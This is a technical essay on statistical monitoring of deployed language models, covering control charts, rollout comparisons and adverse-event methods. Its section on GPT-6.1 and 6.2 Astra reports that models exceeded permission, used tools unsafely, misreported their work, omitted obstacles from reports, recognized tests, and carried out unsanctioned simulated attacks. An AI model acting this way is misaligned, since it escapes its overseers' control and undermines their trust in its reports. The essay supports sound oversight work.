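A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small shifts faster without so many false alarms. It adds up deviations from the baseline, so that several slightly high days count together. With *y* as the day's distance from the baseline in standard deviations, the chart keeps one sum for rises and one for falls:

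$$C_t^+ = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + y_t - k), \qquad C_t^- = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^- - y_t - k)$$

An alarm occurs when either sum exceeds *h*, for which 5 is a standard choice. Subtracting the allowance *k* each day pulls the sum back toward zero when nothing has changed. The allowance is half the shift that the company wants to detect quickly, so *k* = 0.5 for a one-sigma shift.

Suppose refusal rates on six successive days are 4.3%, 4.2%, 4.4%, 4.1%, 4.4% and 4.3%. None is near the upper limit of 4.59%. The upper sum starts at zero and goes to 1.03, 1.55, 3.09, 3.10, 4.64 and 5.68, and the alarm comes on the sixth day. The day the sum last left zero gives a rough date for the change, which helps whoever searches the release log. This date can be too early. In a simulated example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, the mean rose at the eighth observation, but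 the sum had been above zero since the second.

An exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, plots a running average that gives recent days more weight:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)z_{t-1}$$

$$\text{limits} = \mu \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}$$

The baseline mean is *μ*. A smaller *λ* gives more weight to older observations. With *λ* = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, the limits in the refusal example settle at about 3.81% and 4.19%. Over the same six days, the average reaches 4.192% on day five, just above that day's upper limit of 4.181%.

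The textbook gives these average run lengths, in points, for a baseline whose mean and standard deviation are known exactly:

| Shift in the mean | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | CUSUM with head start | EWMA (*λ* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 430 | 465 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 | 29 | 40 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
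| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift about as fast as the full set of run rules, with roughly a fifth of the false alarms. In the refusal example, it would cut the average number of extra refusals before an alarm from 430,000 to about 100,000. The three-sigma chart is quicker only for large, sudden shifts, so many operators run both. An EWMA performs similarly to a CUSUM, and the choice between them seems mostly a matter of taste, though an average is easier to explain to an executive than a cumulative sum.

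With a head start, the sums begin at *h*/2 instead of zero. The textbook recommends this after a repair, in case the repair did not work. A company could use a head start after a rollback or a change to the system prompt, when it has a specific reason to expect trouble.

### Choosing the limit from a false-alarm rate

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor deployed language models with such methods, and names refusal behavior among the things to watch. Xie writes the alarm time in a general form:

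$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1,\ldots,Z_t) > b\}$$

*Z* is the daily score, and *W* is the statistic the chart computes from the scores so far, which may be today's distance from the baseline, a cumulative sum or a weighted average. The chart raises an alarm the first time *W* exceeds *b*. Xie requires that *b* be set from the false-alarm rate under normal conditions. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment, but the older literature solidly supports this requirement.

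*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, shows why no universal *b* exists. It tested CUSUM thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations on 48 runs, each containing an artificial change. No threshold detected the change in every run. *KAISEN* recommends no default and says users must fix a target false-alarm rate in advance, then calibrate the threshold on data from their own population. In one group of patients the strictest setting gave no false alarms, but *KAISEN* presents this as a caution, because a degraded model would keep scoring patients during the long delay before an alarm. For EWMA charts, *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) cites typical targets of 200 to 370 points between false alarms.

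*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) sets an alert threshold without deriving it from an error rate. It sorts a model's answers into five behavioral categories and computes their entropy, which is zero when all answers fall into one category and grows as they spread out. A change of more than 0.001 nats (a unit of entropy) from one step to the next triggers an alert, followed by retraining. Fadli calls this value "a tunable parameter" and suggests less than 0.0005 for safety-critical systems and 0.002 for systems with less at stake, but gives no false-alarm rate for any of these values.

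A rough calculation suggests that the false-alarm rate would be very high. The published algorithm draws 50 answers at each step. The entropy is 0.098 if the answers split 49 to 1 between two categories and 0.168 if they split 48 to 2, so a single answer changes the measure by 70 times the threshold. An unchanged model that gives the less common kind of answer 2.5% of the time has an entropy close to the 0.12 that Fadli reports for instruction-tuned models. Two successive draws of 50 from that model would differ in their counts, and so raise an alert, about 73% of the time. Tightening the threshold to 0.0005 would make practically no difference for such a model, because a change of one answer far exceeds both thresholds. Fadli's measure may still be useful, but its threshold has to be based on how much the measure varies when the model stays the same.

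### Estimating the baseline

The run lengths in the table assume a known baseline, but in practice the company estimates it. The textbook divides control charting into two phases. In Phase I, analysts use past data to find and remove special causes and to set the limits. In Phase II, they apply those limits to new data. The textbook recommends at least 25 samples for Phase I, and Anhøj and colleagues consider limits less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 data points.

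In one of the textbook's examples, four of 25 samples from a factory making electrical coils fell outside the limits. Investigators traced three of them to a new supplier, an overheated oven and the wrong die, and removed those samples because the causes were preventable. They found no cause for the fourth, but the textbook recommends removing it as well and collecting more data. That seems to be a mistake for a safety metric. Removing unexplained extremes narrows the limits and makes the process look steadier than it was, and a reviewer would rightly ask who chose which days to leave out. A company should exclude a day only if it has recorded the cause in writing.

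Even careful estimates tend to produce too many false alarms. With the usual amount of Phase I data, the estimated standard deviation is too low half the time and more than 10% too low one time in ten. A 10% underestimate raises the false alarm rate on a three-sigma chart from one in 370 points to one in 144. The textbook describes a correction by Gandy and Kvaløy, who resample the baseline data many times to see how far off the estimates could be and widen the limits accordingly. For an EWMA chart with 100 baseline observations, *L* rises from 2.938 to 3.384, which gives 90% confidence that the average run length is at least the intended 465. With the wider limits, the chart takes slightly longer to detect a real change.

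### Cycles and carry-over

Anhøj and colleagues advise against using Shewhart charts on strongly seasonal or autocorrelated data without first adjusting the data or the model. Behavioral metrics are likely to be both.

Cycles can come from users' habits, but a model's own performance may also vary by the hour. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, with the same prompt and settings. The 6,930 answers showed no overall drift, but daily and weekly cycles made up about 20% of the variance in the averaged scores, and the combined swing from peak to trough was 14% of the full scale. Their hypothesis is that providers take shortcuts when their servers are busy. The study covers only one problem and one model. Still, a company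 that runs its fixed test prompts at 3 a.m. one week and at noon the next could mistake a time-of-day effect for a change in the model. *GardenBench* (2026) avoids this by giving the same models the same prompts at the same time every day, for less than $50 a run.

Autocorrelation means today's value resembles yesterday's. A news story that raises refusals on Monday will probably still raise them on Tuesday. Successive days then differ little, so a standard deviation estimated from day-to-day differences is too small. If the correlation between neighboring days is 0.5, the estimate is about 30% too low, and points from an unchanged process fall outside the three-sigma limits about once in 30 days instead of once in 370. Laney's correction uses the same differences, so it has the same problem. A CUSUM can produce even more false alarms, because it adds up a run of high days as if they were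 independent.

Xie addresses this by looking for a change in each score given the scores before it. A company can forecast today's value from recent days and chart the forecast error. It can also set the control limits by simulation, as *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* suggests for data whose dependence is uncertain. If the company simulates by resampling its own history, it should draw whole weeks rather than single days, because shuffling the days would destroy the pattern it needs to preserve.

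### Slow drift and when to reset the baseline

A baseline can be fixed, such as the first month after a release, or rolling, such as the previous 28 days. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared the two on a simulated group of five AI agents that learned from one another. The fixed baseline produced repeated alarms as the agents learned normally. The rolling baseline adapted to this learning and raised few alarms, but it also adapted to harmful change. A shift that took 10 steps exceeded the limits, while a shift of the same final size spread over 800 steps mostly stayed within them. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

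In the refusal example, suppose the rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. The average of the previous 28 days lags by 14.5 days, so each day's rate is about 0.15 points above it, well within the limits of about 0.6 points. A three-sigma chart with that rolling baseline could go a year without raising an alarm while the refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 7.65%. A CUSUM against the fixed baseline of 4.0% would raise an alarm after about 24 days, when the rate was 4.24%.

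It makes sense to keep both a rolling and a fixed baseline. The rolling baseline helps detect sudden changes in traffic that is always evolving. The fixed baseline should be the last state of the product that someone reviewed and approved, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

The fixed baseline needs a rule for resetting, or people will reset it whenever alarms become annoying. The textbook gives a good example from a plant that made cardboard cans for orange juice. The plant took 30 samples and traced two bad ones to an inexperienced operator and a new batch of cardboard. Excluding those two samples, 21.5% of cans were defective. Engineers then adjusted the machine, 24 further samples were clearly better, and the plant recalculated its limits from those samples. The reset was justified because the plant had made a deliberate change on a known date and had evidence that the defect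 rate had fallen.

By the same standard, a company may reset its refusal baseline after a release intended to change refusals, once reviewers have checked that the new level is acceptable. It should not reset a baseline because the metric has settled at a new level that nobody can explain. For each reset, the company should keep a record of the old baseline, the reason for the change and who approved it. A new baseline takes three to four weeks of daily points to become reliable. A company that ships a model every month will therefore spend most of its time with limits that are not yet reliable, and will need other methods to compare each release with the one it replaces.

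### Anthropic's Claude Code postmortem

In the spring of 2026, a series of changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse for several weeks before the company had found and fixed them all. The problem was quality rather than safety, but it shows what a company's charts would have to cope with. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces users' complaints to three changes:

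| Change | In effect | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions on the same models that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

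Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually reversed the decision.

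The bug came from a change meant to save users money. When someone returned to a session after an hour, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working but lost the reasoning behind its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

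The last change told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the instruction.

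Anthropic began investigating reports in early March. At first they were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

A chart of all traffic would have performed poorly for the same reason. Suppose a bug affects 5% of sessions and doubles their complaint rate from 4% to 8%. The overall rate rises from 4.0% to 4.2%. In a daily sample of 10,000 sessions, this is the one-sigma shift that a three-sigma chart takes 44 days to detect and a CUSUM takes ten. A change that lasted only four days, like the instruction to be brief, would probably not trigger an alarm. A separate chart of the 500 affected sessions a day would have an upper limit of 6.6% and about an 86% chance of an alarm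 on the first day.

The company would have to know which slice to chart, and few people would think in advance of sessions idle for over an hour. But it can record each session's version, default settings and experiments, and open a temporary chart for every change it ships. More charts mean more false alarms in total, a problem that designers of clinical alerts have also faced. Anthropic's remedies address the period before full release. It promised a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence. More of its staff will also use the exact version that the public gets.

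### A decline that starts before the baseline

If Anthropic had started a new chart in the middle of March, the degraded service would have become its baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), a study from November, found an extreme version of this problem within single conversations. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations of 100 turns, keeping track of things such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact correct answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even where the questions never got harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation so far, accuracy after turn 20 was between 65% and 71%.

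Şenol then tested whether five standard detectors, including CUSUM and EWMA, could have given a warning. He set their thresholds so that no more than 5% of conversations without a scheduled change would raise an alarm. In a replay of an earlier experiment with shorter tasks, the best configuration caught 6.7% of changes. In the long conversations, detectors watching measures such as coherence and consistency caught at most 11% of scheduled changes within 33 turns. When the detectors watched accuracy itself, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% target, because the conversations meant to represent normal behavior were collapsing too. The decline began at turn 1, before any reference period.

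Some of the measures also improved as performance got worse. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity of its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was reasoning consistently from a mistaken understanding of the task, so a chart of similarity would have looked reassuring.

Part of the failure was a shortage of data. If a window of *W* turns is pooled over *m* conversations, the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple threshold can detect is

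$$\delta \geq \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

where *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's correctness before and after the drop, and the *z* values depend on the false-alarm rate *α* and the detection rate *β*. Starting from 80% accuracy, with a window of 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for 18. The actual detectors did worse in simulation and needed a drop of about 50 points in a single conversation. The scheduled changes were between 10 and 30.

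A company with millions of conversations can pool them to get enough data, but pooling doesn't supply the missing baseline. The models in the study were small or old and the tasks were narrow, so a current model may hold up much better over 100 turns. Even so, the baseline is missing for any harm that begins with first use. If a chatbot starts to foster dependence in a user's first week, that user's history contains no healthy period to compare with. The baseline has to come from elsewhere, such as new users of an earlier version at the same stage.

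### A change is not necessarily a harm

Control limits describe what a process normally does. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* points out that they have no relationship to specification limits, which are based on what the customer needs, and advises against drawing both on one chart. For example, after the engineers' adjustments, the orange-juice plant's chart showed a stable process with no special causes, but its 11% rate of defective cans was still unacceptable.

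Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate the two matters formally for clinical prediction models. One test asks whether the data have changed at all. Another asks whether performance *M* has fallen by more than a tolerance *τ* between two dates:

$$H_0: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \leq \tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau$$

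The tolerance is a judgment about what drop would matter to patients, and no amount of baseline data can supply it.

Suppose a company decides it can tolerate a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the refusal rate, from 4.0% to 4.3%. It judges 70,000 conversations in a week and finds a rate of 4.35%. That is more than four standard deviations above the baseline, so if sampling is the main source of variation, the rate has almost certainly changed. But the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is 4.22%, so the company can't yet be confident that the rise exceeds its tolerance. If the rate were 4.5%, the lower end would be 4.37%, and the company could be confident. A rate of 4.35% therefore justifies an investigation, while 4.5% would support a stronger response, provided the company had good reasons for choosing 0.3 points.

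A stable metric can be just as misleading. If 0.15% of users show signs of emotional attachment every week, a control chart of that share will raise only false alarms, however much harm those users suffer. A company that relies on control charts alone has in effect accepted whatever level of harm existed when it set the baseline.

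## Testing a new release against the old one while it rolls out

A control chart compares this week with earlier weeks, so anything else that changed in the meantime can look like an effect of the new model. In a staged rollout, a company can instead compare two groups of users in the same week. It gives the new model to a small random share of users, compares their metrics with those of users still on the old model, and then either increases the share or withdraws the release.

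If a news story doubles the harmful share of requests on launch day, that alone can raise the overall refusal rate, as it did in the earlier example, from 3.0% to 4.8%. In a staged rollout, the rate rises in both groups, and the difference between them stays near zero if the models behave alike. The effects of weekends, holidays and a new version of the judge also cancel out, provided the same judge labels both groups. The judge may still make more mistakes on the new model's writing style, so human reviewers should check flagged users from both groups without knowing which model each user had.

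The developer has to assign users, rather than individual conversations, at random to the old or new release, because emotional reliance builds up over many conversations. Many real rollouts aren't random. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* describes releasing the model first to a limited set of organizations and then to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. This schedule limits early exposure, but comparing paying users with free users would mix the model's effect with differences between the two groups.

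The new model's growing share of users can also bias the comparison. Suppose the two models are identical, 1% of users have the new one in the first week and 50% in the second, and exam season raises the rate of emotional attachment from 0.15% to 0.20% in the second week. Pooled over both weeks, the rate is 0.199% for the new model and 0.167% for the old one, because most of the new model's data come from the second week. The company should calculate the difference within each week and then combine the differences.

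Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, warned that gradual rollouts may release harmful behaviors before developers have fully mitigated them (Fortune, 2025). He is right about severe harms, which need tests before anyone outside the company has the model. OpenAI ran a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the new model drew about half as many higher-severity flags. A simulation of coding tasks can't show whether people become attached to a chatbot, so measuring dependency still requires a rollout.

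### The largest acceptable worsening

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the models are equally safe and asks whether the data contradict it. With little data, almost nothing will. A non-inferiority test, a standard tool in drug trials, starts from the opposite assumption, that the new model is unacceptably worse:

$$H_0: p_N - p_O \geq \Delta \qquad\qquad H_1: p_N - p_O < \Delta$$

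Here *p*_N and *p*_O are the rates under the new and old models, and Δ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in the rate that the company will accept. The new model passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for *p*_N − *p*_O is below Δ.

In this example, the old rate is 0.15% and the margin is 0.03 percentage points. The table uses 90% intervals, which leave a 5% chance of error at each end.

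| Users per group | Cases, old model | Cases, new model | Difference in points (interval) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | 18 | 0.030 (−0.064 to 0.124) | Keep the share where it is and collect more data |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,520 | 0.002 (−0.007 to 0.011) | Expand |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,650 | 0.015 (0.006 to 0.024) | Expand, but investigate |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,750 | 0.025 (0.016 to 0.034) | Hold and investigate |
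| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0.050 (0.040 to 0.060) | Withdraw |

The test with 10,000 users per group finds no significant difference, but its data are compatible with an 83% rise in the number of attached users. Even 15 cases in each group would be compatible with a 60% rise. A release with 1,650 cases, by contrast, is significantly worse than the old model but still within the margin.

For a product with 800 million weekly users, a margin of 0.03 percentage points is 240,000 people, and a company should be able to explain why it would accept that many additional cases. The margin applies to each release separately, so five releases that each raise the rate by 0.03 points would double it from 0.15% to 0.30% without any of them failing the test. This is another reason to keep a fixed baseline.

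### How many users the test needs

The number of users required in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_O(1-p_O)+p_N(1-p_N)\,]}{(p_N-p_O)^2}$$

where *α* is the false-alarm rate and 1 − *β* is the power, the probability of detecting a real rise of the stated size. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% then takes about 226,000 users per group. With 10,000 per group, the test would miss that rise about 87% of the time. Showing that an equally safe model is within the 0.03-point margin takes a similar number, about 206,000 per group.

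For a company with 800 million weekly users, 226,000 people is less than 0.03% of users, so the company has no statistical reason to start the rollout at 1%, which would expose 8 million. It can reduce exposure further by making the old-model group larger. If that group is ten times the size of the new-model group, about 134,000 people need to be on the new model. A company with only a million users would need nearly half of them to fill two equal groups.

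These figures assume perfect labels. With the judge from the earlier example, which has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the flagged share would rise only from 0.220% to 0.244%, and the test would need about 498,000 users per group. For a large company, the cost of labeling is therefore likely to limit the test more than the number of users does.

Testing more metrics makes a safe release more likely to trigger a false alarm or fail a required test. If a company runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a harmless release, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If it instead requires the release to pass 20 independent non-inferiority tests with 80% power each, a model exactly as safe as the old one has about a 1% chance of passing them all. It makes more sense to reserve formal margins for a few metrics closely tied to harm, run those tests on enough users, and use the other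 metrics to start investigations.

### Looking at the results more than once

Companies will check the data during a rollout, and for a safety metric they should, but every check is another chance for a false alarm. A two-sided 5% test raises an alarm when the difference between the releases exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the models are identical, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% with two evenly spaced checks, 14% with five, and 19% with ten. The last figure is lower than the 40% that ten independent tests would give because successive checks share most of their data.

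Group-sequential boundaries solve this for a fixed schedule of looks. The company decides in advance how many times it will look and what total false-alarm rate it will accept, then uses a stricter limit at each look so that the total comes out right. The two classic versions come from the statisticians Pocock and O'Brien and Fleming. For ten looks, the limits in standard errors are:

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
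|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 2.09 |
| Total false-alarm rate | 19% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien and Fleming's limits make an early stop nearly impossible and leave the final test almost as powerful as a single test. Keeping 80% power requires a maximum sample only about 4% larger, compared with 30% larger for Pocock's limits. Drug trials often use O'Brien and Fleming's limits because stopping early on a lucky result would be a mistake. Pocock's limits seem better for withdrawing a harmful model, because the company wants to act on a large early difference. It can still use O'Brien and Fleming's limits for the decision to expand, where speed matters less.

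Both methods depend on the schedule. If the company adds an eleventh look because the tenth was nearly significant, the 5% no longer holds. With a confidence sequence, the company can look every hour, stop whenever it likes or extend the test, and the guarantee still holds. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, constructed so that every one of them contains the true value with a stated overall probability. The company can withdraw the release when the lower end of the interval rises above the margin and expand it when the upper end falls below the margin. However, these intervals are wider than ordinary ones. One common kind of 95% confidence sequence is about 55% wider even at the sample size for which the analyst has tuned it.

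E-values give the same freedom and are easier to understand when described as a bet. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the company bets on which group the next attached user will come from. If the models are equally harmful, the odds are even. The company starts with a stake of 1, and its current stake is the e-value. Suppose it is looking for a rise from 0.15% to 0.18%. If the rise were real, 6 in every 11 attached users would come from the new-model group, so the company multiplies its stake by 12/11 each time one comes from that group and by 10/11 each time one comes from the old-model group.

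If the models are alike, the expected stake remains 1. Ville's inequality then implies that an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the company checks. If the new model's true rate is 0.18%, the stake reaches 20 after about 720 cases on average, or 220,000 users per group. If the new model has doubled the rate to 0.30%, the average falls to about 114 cases, or 25,000 users per group. A fixed test of 226,000 users per group would have exposed nine times as many people.

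### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

The bet above takes every label as correct. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, handle unreliable automated labels while keeping the freedom to look at any time. At each step, people label a few cases and a model labels many more. In simplified notation, the estimate is

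$$\hat{R}_t = \eta\,\bar{J}_{\text{many}} + \left(\bar{H}_{\text{few}} - \eta\,\bar{J}_{\text{few}}\right)$$

*J̄*_many is the average automated label on the cases people did not see. *H̄*_few and *J̄*_few are the average human and automated labels on the cases people labeled. The term in brackets corrects the automated labels for their average error, so the estimate is unbiased even if the labeling model is poor. The method uses past data to adjust the weight *η*, which sets how much the estimate relies on automated labels.

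The method averages these estimates from the start of monitoring and uses a confidence sequence to put a lower bound *L* on the average risk so far. It also puts an upper bound *U*₀ on the risk under normal conditions before deployment. The alarm occurs when

$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where *ε*_tol is the tolerated worsening, which has the same role as the non-inferiority margin.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model answering benchmark questions, with one human label and 15 automated labels at each step. From step 200 they added questions the model could not answer, and by step 280 its average error had passed the permitted level. Monitoring with human labels alone raised an alarm at around step 530. The combined method raised one at around step 500, which shortened the delay after step 280 by about 12%. With GPT-4.1, a better labeling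 model, the alarm came at about step 450. In an image-recognition test, the delay fell from about 200 steps to 160, while a method with no human labels during deployment raised no alarm.

The default target for the total false-alarm rate was 25%, meaning a model that never exceeds the tolerance would have a one-in-four chance of ever triggering an alarm, however long monitoring lasts. In a separate test with a 15% target, the observed rate stayed below it. A company might accept 25% for alarms that prompt an investigation, but it would want a much lower rate for those that prompt a rollback.

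The gains were modest and are not guaranteed. Adding automated labels widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is therefore faster only if the labels reduce the variance enough to compensate. For a rare behavior, the method also saves far too few human labels to make labeling cheap. With the 80%-sensitive judge from the earlier example, even unlimited automated labels would reduce the required human labels only from 226,000 per group to somewhat more than 120,000. A chatbot company would have to combine the method with Pinterest's approach of sampling risky cases more often.

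The running average is also slow to detect harms that begin late. If a model behaves well for 100 days and then badly for 10, the good days dominate its average. A CUSUM reacts faster, but will eventually raise a false alarm on any model.

### Harms that take weeks, and holdout groups

Suppose 0.15% of users are attached to the old model, and a new model raises that share by 0.01 percentage points for each week that people use it. After two weeks the new model's rate is 0.17%, and a one-sided 5% test with 100,000 users per group has about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. After eight weeks the rate is 0.23%, and the chance is about 99%. A company that completes its rollout in two weeks has no old-model users left to compare with by week eight.

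The company can keep a comparison group by leaving a random set of users, called a holdout, on the old model after everyone else has moved. For a product with 800 million weekly users, a holdout of 400,000 is only 0.05% of the total. The company compares the two groups at the same time since assignment, such as in week eight for both, because users may react to any new model with a temporary change in behavior in the first few days.

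The company also has to count people by the group they started in, because if the new model's most attached users leave, the model will look safer than it is. Dividing the number of cases by everyone originally assigned to the group keeps changes in the number of unattached users from moving the metric, but it still misses the attached users who left. The company should compare departure rates between the groups and, where it can, survey those who left.

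Holdouts have drawbacks besides the expense of running two models. If the company learns that the old model is more harmful, it can't justify keeping people on it just to measure the difference, so the holdout needs its own stopping rule. An urgent safety fix has to reach both groups. And if the company ships a model every month, a three-month holdout will measure the combined effect of three releases. That helps detect a series of small regressions, but it won't show which release was responsible.

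### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, based on a comparison with its predecessor before any public rollout. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of how the model regressed. It would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done.

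The model had also become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, but this gain was not enough to make up for its losses elsewhere. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task "hits friction". A threshold based on the previous model therefore has to specify whether a gain on one metric can make up for a loss on another.

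OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Using Astra's 0% as the threshold for the next model is awkward, because a single violation would look like a regression. If the 0% came from 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so one violation in the next 100 would be weak evidence of a change.

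Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that test decided the matter. Kanchwala notes that the Journal's report did not name the two evaluations in which the model did worse. Press accounts give the direction of the change, but no scores, sample sizes or margin. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI evidently accepted some regression when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the system card discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, but this does not reassure Mowshowitz, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being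 tested. If models behave better when they recognize a test, a new model that recognizes tests more often could match its predecessor's score and still behave worse in use.

The predecessor may itself be a poor standard. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (cited in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson approves of the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that OpenAI made it alone, under commercial pressure to have the best model on the market. A published margin would not remove that pressure, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to change the threshold unnoticed. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the regression that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra was larger than the one OpenAI accepted in November.

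## Drug-safety methods: finding rare harms in user reports

A rollout test compares only the behaviors the company chose to measure, and it can miss harms that affect very few people. With 226,000 people on the new model, as in the earlier example, a harm that affects one user in a million has about a 20% chance of appearing at least once. Users may notice such a harm before it shows up in any metric. But complaints, such as the emails OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025, mean little without a way to judge whether there are more of them than usual.

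Drug regulators have the same difficulty. A trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. After a drug goes on sale, regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and manufacturers and search them for patterns, a practice called pharmacovigilance. The European Union's database, EudraVigilance, held 31.2 million reports about 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Many patients and doctors never report a reaction, and regulators usually have no reliable count of the people who took the drug, so they can't calculate its risk by dividing reports by patients.

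### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators get around the missing count by asking whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Candore, Monzon and colleagues, in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, sort cases into four groups, according to whether they involve the drug and whether they involve the reaction. A chatbot company could sort its complaints the same way:

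| | Dependency complaints | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | *a* = 24 | *b* = 2,976 | 3,000 |
| Other models | *c* = 60 | *d* = 19,940 | 20,000 |

The two simplest measures are the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR):

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{0.8\%}{0.3\%} = 2.67 \qquad\qquad \text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = 2.68$$

They are nearly equal when the complaint is rare. Both are calculated from complaints, so a ratio of 2.67 does not mean that users of the new model are 2.67 times as likely to become dependent.

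A chi-squared statistic measures how hard the difference would be to explain by chance. With *N* as the total number of reports,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{N(ad-bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)} = 17.9$$

If the two shares were really equal, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

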